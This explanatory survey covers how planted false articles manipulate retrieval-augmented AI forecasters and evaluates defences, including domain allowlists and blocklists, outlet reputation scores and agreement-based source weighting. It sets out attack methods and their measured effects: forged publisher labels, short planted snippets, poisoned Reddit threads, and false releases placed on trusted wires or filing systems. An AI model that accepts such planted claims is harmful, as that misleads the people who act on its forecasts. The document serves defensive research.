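# Screening Retrieved Evidence for AI Forecasters by Source, Publication History and Signs of Machine Writing

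## How a planted article reaches a forecasting system

A retrieval-augmented forecaster uses a language model to search for documents, read them and then give a forecast. The forecast is usually a probability for a yes/no question, such as whether a bill will pass by June or whether a company will go bankrupt this year. The model cannot do this well from memory because its training data stop at a certain date. Its information about later events comes almost entirely from the articles its search returns, and anyone who can put up a web page or pay for a press release can add to much of the material it searches.

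The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower is better, and a forecaster who answers 0.5 to everything scores 0.25. The system in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) scored 0.179, against 0.149 for the combined forecasts of the people on the same forecasting platforms. By July 2026 the gap had more or less closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* lists several systems that are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters (people with an exceptional forecasting record), although the comparison extrapolates from human forecasts that the institute last collected in 2024. In a more direct contest, reported in *FutureEval Summer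 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), ten professional forecasters finished 0.26 points per question ahead of a team of the ten best bots, a lead far too small to distinguish from luck.

Low cost is a large part of the appeal of AI forecasters. A team of superforecasters takes weeks and charges thousands of dollars (Alexander, 2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*), and prediction markets cover only a small sample of questions. Deployers can't just turn off search to avoid planted articles, because doing so can make forecasts less accurate. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, tested a system from the investment firm Bridgewater on prediction-market questions. Its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.116 without search and 0.085 with it.

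### One question, step by step

A planted article is one that somebody publishes in order to move a forecast, with an invented or altered fact in it. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, ran the first large test of such articles, on a pipeline that follows the design of Halawi and colleagues. One of their questions was whether Tether, the issuer of a dollar-pegged cryptocurrency, would be insolvent in 2025. The system handled it like this:

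1. The model breaks the question into sub-questions and writes five search queries from them. The question itself serves as a sixth query.
2. A retriever compares the queries with the articles in a news archive and returns the 20 closest in meaning. It considers only articles that the crawler had collected in the 60 days before the forecast date.
3. The model rates the relevance of each article to the question from 1 to 6. Articles with a 4 or better stay, up to ten of them.
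4. The model condenses each remaining article into at most eight bullet points.
5. The model reads all the bullet points, writes out reasons for no and reasons for yes, weighs them and gives a probability. It does this five times, because the same prompt produces a somewhat different number on each run.
6. The median of the five numbers becomes the forecast.

With only genuine news in the archive, the system forecast a 0.15 probability that Tether would become insolvent. The prediction market stood at 0.09, and Tether did not become insolvent. Lu and Zhang then added five invented articles about reserve shortfalls and regulatory findings. All five passed the relevance rating, and the forecast rose to 0.95, which raised the Brier score on this question from 0.02 to 0.90. The articles were not written especially carefully. One that Lu and Zhang print reports that Tether has filed for bankruptcy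 and includes a comment from a "Jane Doe" at "XYZ Investment Bank".

Two of the six steps, the relevance rating and the median, do not protect against planted articles, though they appear to. The relevance rating measures whether an article is on topic, which an article written for the question always is. Across all questions, the planted articles averaged 5.8 on the six-point scale and the genuine ones 3.4. The median guards against one stray sample, but here all five samples came from the same bullet points.

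A filter is any rule that removes or down-weights a retrieved document before the model forecasts, and it can be applied in four places. The earliest is the search request, where a deployer can tell the search service which domains to include or leave out. Alur and colleagues did this for a different purpose, to keep prediction-market prices out of their tests. The second is the index, the stored collection that the search runs over. Its owner can decide what enters, record when each article and domain first appeared, or split the collection into parts. A deployer whose system searches the open web through someone else's service can't control the index in these ways.

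Most filters work on the retrieved set, between steps 2 and 4, because by then the full text is available. A program can score how predictable an article's wording is, estimate whether a language model wrote it, look for near-copies, or ask another model whether the story is fabricated. The last place to filter is the prompt, where a deployer can add the source and date of each passage and an instruction to discount weak sources. Each of these filters has a known bypass, and most throw out some genuine news.

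Prompt instructions have so far done little to protect forecasters from planted articles. Lu and Zhang told one version of their forecaster to lean on base rates and distrust speculative or single-source reports, but planted articles shifted its forecasts at least as much as those of the version without these instructions. They also put different publisher names on the same articles, which barely changed the effect. The average shift toward the attacker's side was 0.215 with the names of major wire services, 0.212 with obscure domains and 0.214 with the outlets most common in the archive. Making a forecaster take the source into account therefore probably requires a check outside the model.

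### The attacker

The attacker in this research can only publish articles. The attacker knows the forecasting question and wants to push the forecast in a particular direction, but cannot see or change the model, its prompts, the retriever or the search queries, and gets no feedback from the system. The articles contain false news but no commands addressed to the model, so this attack differs from prompt injection, in which a web page carries hidden instructions.

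An attacker can publish a false article easily enough through a private domain, a content farm, a site that accepts posts from users, or a paid press-release wire. Commercial news search covers many of these alongside the major publishers. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) cites two older frauds of this type. In 2015, a false takeover offer for Avon, filed on the US securities regulator's database, raised the company's shares by 20%. In 2021, a fake press release about a partnership with Walmart raised the price of the cryptocurrency Litecoin by about 30% before Walmart denied it.

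Michigan Public's *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets* (2026) covers a case closer to forecasting, involving bogus election polls. A spokesman for the prediction market Kalshi said that its prices barely reacted, and that news outlets and campaigns touted a fake poll as real. Kalshi has an obvious interest in giving that account, but if it is right, the fake poll reached the news coverage that a retrieval-augmented forecaster reads.

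### What the experiments measure

The main measure of success for the attacker is the reversal rate (some papers call it the flip rate). Take the clean run, meaning a run of the same system on the same question with no planted article, and keep only the questions where its forecast opposes the attacker. The reversal rate is the share of those that move to the attacker's side once the planted article is in play:

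reversal rate = Pr(attacked forecast on the attacker's side | clean forecast on the other side)

A forecast on a yes/no question reverses when it crosses 0.5, so the Tether forecast's move from 0.15 to 0.95 is a reversal. A move from 0.15 to 0.45 would not count, although someone could still profit from it. For a question about a stock's return, a reversal is a change from predicting a rise to predicting a fall, or vice versa.

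Some forecasts reverse even without an attack, because the models' answers vary from run to run. A reversal rate measured under attack therefore means little without the rate without an attack for comparison.

A filter is also judged by its detection rate, which is the share of planted articles it catches, and its false positive rate, which is the share of genuine articles it wrongly flags. For a program that looks for machine-written text, the two rates refer to machine-written and human-written articles instead. Both rates are needed because a filter that rejects everything has a detection rate of 100%. When genuine articles outnumber planted ones, even a filter with good rates can discard more genuine articles than planted ones. For example, if a search returns one planted article and ten genuine ones, a filter with a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10% removes, on average,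 0.9 planted articles and one genuine article.

### Small models and a large archive

Lu and Zhang used 500 questions from ForecastBench, a public test that collects questions from prediction platforms and scores the answers once the outcomes are known. Their archive held 17.4 million English articles from Common Crawl News, a free collection of crawled news pages. They kept out later news by dating each article from when the crawler collected it rather than from its printed date. The forecasters ran on open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. One of those models also wrote the planted articles, which were not tuned against the retriever.

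When the planted articles pushed toward yes, one article per question reversed 56% of the eligible forecasts, three reversed 70%, five reversed 74% and ten reversed 89%. When the attacker instead pushed against the clean forecast, whether that was yes or no, five articles reversed 69% with the standard forecaster and 73% with the more cautious one, whose Brier score rose from 0.184 to 0.372.

Some of these reversals are noise, since simply rerunning the standard forecaster reversed about 12% of forecasts. Lu and Zhang also ran a neutral control to measure the effect of extra reading alone. Adding five balanced articles on the same topic moved 30% of forecasts up across the line and 17% down. Five planted articles raised the reversal rate 41 to 54 percentage points above the control's, depending on the forecaster and the direction.

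The more cautious forecaster kept only articles with a relevance of 5 or 6, and at most five of them. This improved its forecasts on clean news. But the stricter cut removed a larger share of the genuine articles than of the planted ones, so 3.7 of the 5 articles it kept were planted, compared with 4.1 of 10 in the looser version. The reversal rate for pushes toward yes rose slightly, from 74% to 77%.

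The study's weak point is that its forecasters were poor. Only 15% of the questions resolved yes, so a program that answered 0.15 every time would have scored 0.127, better than any of them. The standard forecaster did worse with news (0.250) than without it (0.159), because its probabilities rose with the number of articles it read, almost regardless of their content. A better model might well be less easily swayed by what it retrieves.

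### Frontier models and deployed designs

Zhang and Stadie tested that suspicion two months later. They asked five current models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6, Grok 4.20 and the Flash versions of Gemini 3.7 and GLM-5.3) 183 questions about stock returns and 308 prediction-market questions about sports, politics and economic releases. For each question, another model wrote one false article. Zhang and Stadie searched the web to make sure the invented event had not happened, and put the articles through a human review.

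They then ran the attack in two ways. In the forced version, they placed the article at the top of the five passages the model was about to read, to test how a model responds once it has a false story. The article reversed 82% of opposing forecasts on stocks and 74% on prediction markets. Across models, the rates ranged from 75% to 97% on stocks and from 73% to 77% on markets. The rate was lowest for sports questions, at 51%, and reached 88% for politics.

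Without a planted article, 17% of opposing stock forecasts reversed on a second run, many because they were so close to zero that a small change flipped the sign. On market questions, 5% reversed. A genuine article that the system had not already found, placed in the same top position, changed 22% of stock decisions and 17% of market decisions. The false article changed 64% and 52%, respectively. Any new article shifts these systems' forecasts a little, but most of the false article's effect comes from its invented claim.

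In the other version, Zhang and Stadie added the article to the archive without ensuring that the system would retrieve it. The design of the search matters a great deal here. Besides testing forecasters that search once, they rebuilt two deployed systems from their published descriptions. The AIA Forecaster uses ten agents that search separately and a supervisor model that looks into their disagreements. The xAI system, described by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, gives Grok the question and a set of search tools, then averages eight forecasts. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the share of runs that retrieved the planted article, and the second is the reversal rate.

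| Questions | Single search | AIA design | Grok design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 17% / 33% | 88% / 33% | 90% / 41% |
| Sports | 23% / 16% | 88% / 22% | 85% / 26% |
| Politics | 33% / 31% | 98% / 63% | 97% / 74% |
| Economic releases | 28% / 30% | 89% / 46% | 83% / 57% |

The deployed designs found the article in about nine runs out of ten, because ten agents running slightly different queries find what a single query misses. The single search and the AIA design had the same 33% reversal rate on stocks, but the article did not affect them equally. It caused most of the reversals in the AIA design, whereas the single search rarely retrieved it and most of its reversals were ordinary noise.

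Reading more helps somewhat. An AIA agent reads the false story as one of roughly 22 passages. When the article was forced in, it reversed 54% of the agent's stock forecasts that had opposed it, compared with 80% for a single search using the same models. With Grok 4.20, the difference nearly disappeared (96% against 97%). In one run of the Grok agent, an invented $2.5 billion fine against Disney changed the five-day forecast from a 1.4% gain to a 2.4% loss.

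Zhang and Stadie used another model to review the forecasting models' written reasoning. The invented event was the stated reason for 95% of the single-search forecasts, and only 6% of them expressed any doubt that it was real. The AIA supervisor raised doubts more often, noting in 29% of attacked runs that the story rested on a single report or was missing from other coverage. But its own forecast replaces the agents' average only when its confidence is high, which happened in 10 of 300 runs.

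The 90% figure comes from archives of only 3,000 to 4,500 passages each and rebuilt systems that lacked the vendors' own web search and ranking, so the rate on the live web is unknown. A bigger archive is not necessarily safer, since Lu and Zhang's retriever picked planted articles out of 17.4 million in 84% of cases. Competition from genuine coverage may matter more than size. Zhang and Stadie's single search retrieved the planted article only 5% of the time on questions about whether a price would pass some level, for which the archive held many real price reports.

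### Why average accuracy does not reveal the attack

An operator may not notice such an attack from the forecast scores. Zhang and Stadie checked stock forecasts made with and without the forced attack against later market moves. The clean forecasts got the direction right 48% of the time and the attacked ones 52%, a difference within the noise.

Accuracy fell from 50% to 15% when the planted article pointed to the wrong outcome, and rose from 46% to 86% when it pointed to the right one. The attacker writes before the event and is right about half the time, so the two effects roughly cancel in overall accuracy, but anyone who acts on the forecasts is in practice following the attacker's guesses.

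When Lu and Zhang pushed every forecast toward no, the standard forecaster's Brier score improved from 0.250 to 0.217 because most of the questions resolved no. The score got much worse when they attacked all 500 questions at once and always pushed against the clean forecast, but a real attacker is more likely to care about one question or a handful. If Tether had been the only target, the average score over the 500 questions would have worsened by less than 0.002, and only after the question had resolved.

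## Domain allowlists and blocklists

The simplest filter checks only which website carries an article. An allowlist restricts a forecaster to the domains it names, while a blocklist excludes the domains it names and lets in everything else. A newly registered domain therefore gets past every blocklist until someone adds it. An allowlist excludes the new domain from the start, but it also excludes every genuine outlet that its compilers did not think of.

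### How the matching works

Each web address contains a hostname, such as markets.example.com. Whoever registered the domain example.com controls all of its subdomains and can create as many as they like. Lists therefore usually hold registered domains and apply each entry to all of its subdomains. Finding the registered domain takes some care because endings differ by country. For news.example.co.uk, it is example.co.uk, since anyone can register a name under co.uk.

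A program has to compare domain names from the right-hand end. Anyone can put a trusted name at the start of an address on their own domain, so a check that looks only at the start will admit pages from untrusted domains. Vulners' *Claude Code has a Domain Validation Bypass* reports that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code once had this flaw, and Vulners' *Apify Model Context Protocol (MCP) server* describes the same mistake in a tool that fetches software documentation.

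Thousands of publishers can share one domain on a hosting service. PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist*, a security vendor's guide, warns against allowlisting the parent domain of a cloud service such as Amazon's to reach one customer's files, because any other customer can open a site under the same parent. The vendor is concerned about data theft, but such a broad entry would let in planted articles just as easily. Blogging and newsletter platforms that give each writer a subdomain pose the same problem, so a list should name the individual writer's subdomain.

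How much the forecaster gets to read depends on when the deployer applies the list. If the search request includes the filter, the search service fills all the results with admissible pages. The owner of an index can get the same effect by not storing other pages. Filtering after retrieval works with any search service and a list of any length, but the dropped pages have already taken up places in the results. If 15 of 20 results come from unlisted domains, the forecaster has only five articles to read unless it searches again. An attacker who plants many articles could therefore push genuine news out of the results even if the filter removed every planted article.

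### The filters in OpenAI's and Anthropic's search tools

OpenAI and Anthropic both let deployers filter domains in the search request. According to OpenAI's *Web search*, a deployer can allow up to 100 domains or block up to 100, and each entry covers its subdomains. The filter works only with the current search tool in the Responses API, the interface OpenAI recommends for new programs, so a forecaster built on the older preview tool or on Chat Completions can't use it. The deployer can also request a list of every URL the model consulted, which is often longer than the list of pages it cites.

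Anthropic's *Server tools* describes somewhat finer rules. An entry for a whole domain covers its subdomains, while an entry for one subdomain covers only that subdomain. For web search, an entry can also include a path, so a deployer can block the part of a news site that carries paid posts and keep the rest. The web fetch tool, which opens a page at a known address, checks only the domain, so the model can still open a page under a blocked path if it finds the address elsewhere. A request can include an allowlist or a blocklist, but including both causes an error. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, an administrator can also restrict the searchable domains for a whole organisation.

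OpenAI's limit of 100 domains is low for news. Lu and Zhang tested an allowlist of 2,000 publishers, and the Global Disinformation Index tested a blocklist of 191 sites on Claude. A deployer using lists that long with OpenAI's tool would have to do at least part of the filtering after retrieval.

A second check after retrieval makes sense anyway. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*, a developer reported that blocked domains appeared among the consulted sources in 13 of 213 test cases, and that the number was 5 or 65 in other runs. One person who replied could not reproduce the problem, and it did not recur in two or three of the developer's later runs. The fault may have been temporary, but comparing the consulted addresses with the list takes only a few lines of code.

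### Lu and Zhang's allowlist

Lu and Zhang's attacks used an archive of articles from about 10,600 publishers. For the allowlist test, they kept only the 2,000 publishers that appeared most often. Five planted articles per question, labelled with obscure publishers, then had no effect. The average shift toward yes fell from 0.215 to -0.004, and the reversal rate fell from 74% to 14%, about the same as from rerunning the forecaster alone. When Lu and Zhang relabelled the same articles with the names of listed publishers, the shift returned to 0.213 and 77% of the eligible forecasts reversed.

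The 77% result comes from a test of forged publisher labels. Lu and Zhang added the articles to their own copy of the archive and wrote the labels themselves, and no article appeared on a listed outlet's website. Forged labels are a real danger in an archive that takes the publisher's name from the page or from a feed, because whoever writes the page can write the name too. A deployer who fetches pages directly can ignore the publisher field and check the hostname that the program connected to, which nobody can change by editing an article. To pass that check, an attacker would have to get the article onto the listed site, and the experiment does not measure how hard that is. Lu and Zhang conclude that filters by source need provenance that an attacker can't forge, such as verified domains or signed feeds.

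The list of 2,000 publishers also has a weakness, because outlets qualified by appearing often in the archive, which a content farm can do as well as a newspaper. The list blocked the planted articles because Lu and Zhang had given them obscure publisher names. An attacker who ran a busy site might already have been on it. A deployer who wants more protection has to judge how reliable each outlet is.

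With no attack, the Brier score was almost the same with the allowlist (0.248) as without it (0.250). Lu and Zhang conclude that the list does not reduce accuracy, but this forecaster did better with no news at all (0.159), so it had no accuracy to lose when the list removed four out of five publishers. A system that is more accurate with search, such as the AIA Forecaster, would be a much better test of whether the list reduces accuracy.

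### Blocking known sites

A blocklist can hold only sites that somebody has already identified. The evidence on how much blocking those sites helps comes from questions about current events rather than forecasts. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), by the non-profit Global Disinformation Index, tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on data voids, which are topics that mainstream outlets cover little or not at all. The test questions were based on claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and hardly anyone else covers.

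One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. According to the Global Disinformation Index, it had not. In one run Mistral answered yes, named the Russian defence ministry as its source and added no caveat. Over eight runs its answers fell into four categories, ranging from finding no evidence of the capture to presenting it as settled fact. Claude attributed the claim to Russian state media and said it had found no independent confirmation.

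Each model gave 128 answers on contested or false claims and repeated the claim in about 70% of them. When repeating a claim, Mistral presented it as true 48% of the time and Claude 28%. Mistral flagged or contradicted the repeated claim 20% of the time and Claude 60%.

The researchers saw Claude read the main Russian state outlets, TASS and RT or Sputnik, but never saw Mistral do so. Mistral repeated the claims just as often. A blocklist of these outlets would presumably have changed little for Mistral, because it was getting the same claims from other sources.

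The researchers then gave Claude a blocklist of 191 sites and compared 34 pairs of matched answers. The blocked sites appeared in the search results for 30 of the 34 answers without the list, but for only one with it. The list had no detectable effect on whether Claude accepted the claims, since 10 of the 34 answers agreed with the claim in one condition and 13 in the other. With so few answers, the test could easily have missed a real change of 20 percentage points, so it can't rule out a useful or harmful effect.

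Claude may have found the same claims on sites outside the list, as Mistral apparently did, or it may have found nothing useful once the listed sites were gone. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a small peer-reviewed analysis from 2025, examined why chatbots refer to Kremlin-linked sites. It found little evidence that Russian actors had groomed the models by flooding the web, and suggested gaps in credible information as an alternative explanation. If gaps are the main cause, a blocklist removes the bad page without supplying a good one. A forecaster whose search returns nothing at least relies on its general knowledge, which may be the better outcome when the event is invented.

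A deployer can't assume that the model's developer already blocks notorious sites. Euronews' *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia's sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds* (2026) reports that Reporters Without Borders asked six chatbots for news from RT, Sputnik and other Russian outlets under EU sanctions. Three returned full summaries with links and quotations, sometimes after finding pages stating that the outlets were under sanctions. A forecaster would rarely ask for these outlets directly, as the testers did, but the result suggests that at least some chatbots can still reach sanctioned sites through search.

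### When the trusted source is known in advance

Allowlists look better in medicine, where a professional body often publishes the accepted answer. *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting* (Masanneck, Epping and colleagues, 2025) tested three Perplexity search models on 130 neurology questions. The models answered each question four times with access to the whole web and four times with search restricted to two domains, those of the American Academy of Neurology and its journals. Neurologists graded the answers without knowing which model or setting had produced them.

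| Model | Correct, open web | Correct, two domains only |
|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 60% | 78% |
| Sonar-Pro | 80% | 88% |
| Sonar-Reasoning-Pro | 81% | 89% |

The weakest model, Sonar, gained the most from the restriction. When it cited at least one non-professional source, such as a news site, a blog or a general health portal, its odds of a better grade halved. For Sonar-Reasoning-Pro, the type of source made no significant difference. In the two stronger models, the restriction mostly turned inaccurate answers into correct ones and hardly changed the share of plainly wrong answers.

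Allowlists would probably produce smaller gains elsewhere, because the questions came from the Academy's own guidelines and the list pointed the models to the pages with the answers. Masanneck and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that source quality mattered more than the particular site, because OpenEvidence, a search product limited to biomedical literature, did about as well, with 82% correct. But the two stronger Perplexity models scored almost as high on the open web, which could mean that the particular site mattered more. OpenEvidence is also a different system, so the comparison doesn't firmly support either reading. The study included no planted articles.

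Forecasters seldom know in advance where the decisive report will appear. The first sign of a bankruptcy or a coup may come from a local paper that is not on the allowlist. Some questions have an obvious source, such as the statistics office that will publish an economic figure on a set date. For medicine, Masanneck and colleagues propose, but have not yet tested, a separate step that picks a list to suit each question. A forecaster could do the same, using a narrow list where an authoritative source exists and a wider one elsewhere, though the step that picks the list could make mistakes.

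### Planted text on reputable domains

An allowlist that checks hostnames properly forces an attacker to get the false story onto a listed domain instead of a private one. Many reputable sites publish text that their own staff did not write, and an allowlist admits that text along with everything else on the domain. The attacker doesn't need to succeed often, since a single article reversed most of the opposing forecasts in Zhang and Stadie's tests once the model had read it.

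Press-release wires distribute company announcements for a fee. GlobeNewswire, an established wire, distributed the false release about Walmart and Litecoin on 13 September 2021. The release contained a quotation attributed to Walmart's chief executive. *Cryptos crash after Walmart says it doesn’t plan to start accepting Litecoin* (Morris, 2021) reports that it also referred to a website that did not work. GlobeNewswire blamed a fraudulent user account. The company said that this had never happened before and that it had strengthened its authentication, according to a statement quoted in GOBankingRates' *Phony Litecoin-Walmart Partnership Announcement Has Fraud To Blame as Prices Tumble*.

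A deployer could leave press-release wires off the allowlist, but this would exclude a good deal of genuine company news and might not have kept this story out. *Fake News Alert* (Stafford, 2021), an article on a small cryptocurrency news site, reports that Reuters, Bloomberg and CNBC all ran it. When respected outlets publish a false release, it appears on the domains that an allowlist is meant to admit.

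The hoax lasted only a few hours. Litecoin had lost its whole gain by 11:06 a.m. New York time, when Morris's article appeared. Walmart (2021) issued a denial, and GlobeNewswire told readers to disregard the release. Only a forecaster that ran during those few hours would have read the story without the denial. Walmart had good reason to respond quickly, but a false report about a small company or a provincial election might stay up much longer.

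Official filing systems have a similar gap. Any sensible allowlist for financial questions would include the US securities regulator's database, which carried the false Avon offer. The regulator runs the site, but filers write the documents, so finding a document there shows that somebody filed it but not that its contents are true.

User-written pages, such as those on Reddit, Wikipedia and YouTube, are the easiest way for planted text to reach a forecaster. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied agents that run many searches and write a report with citations, using 176 questions on 11 topics such as investment advice and antivirus software. User-written pages made up 17 to 23% of the addresses that three open-source agents retrieved, and 12% of the citations in Google's Gemini Deep Research. The same few pages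 came up repeatedly for different questions on a topic.

They then simulated the attack without touching the live web, by altering the search results on their way to the agent. The attack needed no new article or domain. In one version, they added as few as 13 words to the snippet of a single page. When the search returned that snippet, 38 to 51% of the reports mentioned what the added words promoted. In another version, the agent received a whole Reddit thread. The planted text made up at most 4% of the thread, and 30 to 53% of the reports mentioned what it promoted.

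Blocking user-written pages stopped the attack but lowered the quality of the reports. An example in OpenAI's documentation blocks Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia for a question about a diabetes drug. The loss in quality could be smaller for forecasting, since Zhang and colleagues measured product and advice reports, and a forecaster may need user-written pages less than someone choosing a restaurant does. It would vary by question. Wikipedia often has a useful history of past elections, and a forum may have the only first-hand accounts of a local dispute.

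Even a list with one well-chosen entry can fail if somebody inside the trusted organisation changes the page. The Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, publishes maps of the front line in Ukraine. In the Global Disinformation Index's test, both Claude and Mistral mentioned it as a place to look for independent confirmation of the Volnoye claim. The prediction market Polymarket uses the institute's map to settle bets, including one in November 2025 on whether Russia would capture the town of Myrnohrad by the 15th. The answer was yes if the map showed any part of a particular intersection in red, according to the rules reproduced in Struct's *Will Russia capture Myrnohard by November 15*.

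The map showed a Russian advance there on the day of the deadline. The bet paid out and the advance then vanished, according to 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting*. The Institute for the Study of War's *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025) confirms that someone made an unauthorised edit on the night of 15 November, but doesn't mention betting. Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout* reports that the market held $1.3 million and that the institute removed a researcher's name from its website three days later. An unnamed source told the magazine that the institute had fired the researcher. The institute did not confirm this, and the motive for the edit remains unproven.

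An insider with access to a trusted page is a stronger attacker than the one in the forecasting experiments, who can only publish articles. No domain list could have filtered out this edit, because it was on the page that the market's rules named. A forecaster that believed the map would even have received a good Brier score, because the market settled according to the map's shading while Ukraine was still fighting for the town.

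## Outlet reputation scores

A reputation score is a number for how reliable an outlet is in general. It can separate a careful newspaper from a sloppy one, and both from a content farm, whereas a domain list can only allow or block an outlet. Some scores come from people who read the outlet's work, and others from programs that look at links, sharing patterns, articles or agreement with other outlets. Human ratings are probably harder to manipulate, but many small and new outlets have none, and an attacker's own site will usually be both.

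### Ratings by people

The company NewsGuard sells reliability ratings of news sites. According to its *Website Rating Process and Criteria*, journalists and editors judge each site on nine criteria of credibility and transparency, which are worth different numbers of points and total 100. The most important is that a site does not publish false or egregiously misleading content at a significant level. If a site appears to fail any criterion, NewsGuard asks the publisher for comment before publishing the rating.

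The score measures how well a site meets the criteria, not how likely its articles are to be true. A site with 70 points has lost 30, possibly for poor transparency, and its articles may be false much less than 30% of the time. A deployer who multiplies the weight of its articles by 0.7 is treating the score as a probability.

NewsGuard used to show a green mark for sites with at least 60 points and a red one for the rest, but its *Note to Users* announced that readers would see the score itself instead. *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search* uses the same cut-off, counting sites below 60 as unreliable. It also uses ratings from Media Bias Fact Check, a website that rates outlets for political bias and factual reporting. Media Bias Fact Check's 10-point scale for factual reporting runs the other way, with unreliable sites scoring 7 or more,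 so a program that confused the two scales would favour the worst outlets.

Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023), in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, compared six sets of ratings. These were NewsGuard, Media Bias Fact Check, Ad Fontes Media, the Iffy index of unreliable sources, and two lists by fact-checkers and researchers. The sets agreed closely, so Lin and colleagues merged them into one score with principal component analysis. This technique looks for the weighted sum

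score = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₆r₆

that spreads the outlets out as much as possible, where r₁ to r₆ are the six ratings and the overall size of the weights is fixed. Judgments that the raters share dominate the sum, and one rater's odd judgments have little effect.

*Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.81 between NewsGuard's and Media Bias Fact Check's ratings, citing Lin and colleagues. This close agreement shows that the raters apply similar standards, although they could still overlook the same problems. If these were the only two sets of ratings, and both had the same spread, the best weighted sum would be their plain average, which would capture (1 + 0.81)/2, or about 90%, of their variation. Combining all six sets gives a score from 0 to 1 for 11,520 domains.

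Merging ratings also involves judgment calls. Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores* reports that a newer combined score uses the French weekly Courrier International, which describes its sources in words, not numbers. An analyst converted each description to a number, using 0.75 by default and 1 for phrases such as "newspaper of record".

### Scores computed by programs

Programs can score far more outlets than people can, and several methods work without any information about the outlet's history. In *Network Information Enhances Unreliable News Domain Detection*, Keßler, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) collected links to 6,106 news domains from 24,658 Telegram chats and connected two domains if the same chats shared both more often than chance would explain. Connected domains tended to have similar scores in Lin and colleagues' list, though the correlation was only 0.22.

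A neural network then classified outlets as reliable, questionable or unreliable, using each outlet's articles and its connections. It was right 63% of the time, compared with 55% for a network that used only the articles and 36% for random guessing. It identified 101 of the 171 unreliable outlets in the test. The network is too inaccurate to use as a cut-off, and it doesn't help with a site that nobody on Telegram has shared yet. It was trained on Lin and colleagues' scores, so it will tend to reproduce any mistakes in them.

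Eldifrawi and colleagues score an outlet using only its articles. A language model checks each article against Google results and judges whether it is accurate, politically biased or propagandistic, and whether its headline is misleading. Each article has a weight of 1/(y − x + 1), where x is the article's year and y is the year of the outlet's newest article, so recent articles count for more. A decision tree then uses the weighted share of articles that received each judgment to rate the outlet's credibility as low, medium or high.

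The method was tested on 300 outlets, 100 at each of the three levels according to Media Bias Fact Check. It was right 88% of the time, compared with 83% when all articles counted equally. On 60 outlets, half of them new, whose articles appeared after the language model's release, it was right 92% of the time. GPT-5.5 was right 56% of the time when it rated the same 60 outlets from memory.

All the mistakes in the main test involved outlets with fewer than eight articles. The Fox News sample was a single accurate, neutral article, so the program rated the outlet highly, although Media Bias Fact Check rates it low. The small-sample problem is worse when someone controls the sample, because an attacker could fill a site with accurate news before publishing the planted article. The method would presumably give that site a good rating, but Eldifrawi and colleagues did not test this.

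Asking a language model for the score is easier still. In the latest version of *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, Yang and Menczer (2023) asked nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta to rate 7,523 news sites from their domain names. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, the models' rankings correlated at 0.79 with one another but at only 0.50 with those of human experts. Agreement between several models is therefore weak evidence that their rating is right. Yang and Menczer suggest that the models agree because they learned from similar text.

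The larger models in each family declined to rate obscure sites more often, and the smaller ones made more mistakes. Five of the nine models mistook aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's site, for the Animal Legal Defense Fund's. Only 41% of the sites received a rating from all nine models. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may recognize more outlets, but no model's training data will include a site registered last week.

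Jia, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *AuthRank*, adapted PageRank, the method that Google used to rank web pages by the links pointing to them. Their system is for reports on cyberattacks, which rarely cite each other, so a language model infers the citations. If a newer document continues the discussion in an older one, the newer one counts as citing it. The authority of document d is then

authority(d) = 0.15/n + 0.85 × Σ authority(j) × share(j→d)

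where n is the number of documents, the sum runs over the documents j that cite d, and share(j→d) is the part of j's total citation weight that goes to d. A citation is worth more if it comes from a document with high authority. The final score also takes account of the document's age and the authors' earlier work.

On a standard set of questions with one to five false documents each, the scores improved the model's accuracy by about 10 to 15% in most cases. In a smaller test, a fictional blog post described an attacker's malware domain as harmless. The model repeated this claim when it did not have the scores, but answered that it did not know when it did.

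The method has a serious drawback for forecasting because the newest document in a collection starts with the minimum score of 0.15/n. Only newer documents can cite older ones, so it has no citations. Until later reports appear, only the authors' records can distinguish a genuine scoop from a planted article. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that new reports by unfamiliar authors score low, but they did not measure how many genuine ones their system would suppress. They also assume that an attacker does not know about the scores and so does not try to raise them.

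### Scoring outlets by agreement

Another approach is to ask many outlets the same questions and trust those that usually agree with the rest. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, do this without any human fact-checking:

1. A language model answers a set of test questions once for each source, reading only that source's documents. If the documents don't cover a question, the source abstains.
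2. Every source starts with a weight of 1. For each question, the answer with the most total weight counts as correct for now.
3. The reliability of a source is the share of its answers that match these provisional answers, leaving out abstentions.
4. The new weight of a source is N × reliability − 1, where N is the number of sources. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the weights stop changing.

The formula gives zero weight to a source with a reliability of 1/N, the reliability of picking at random among N different answers.

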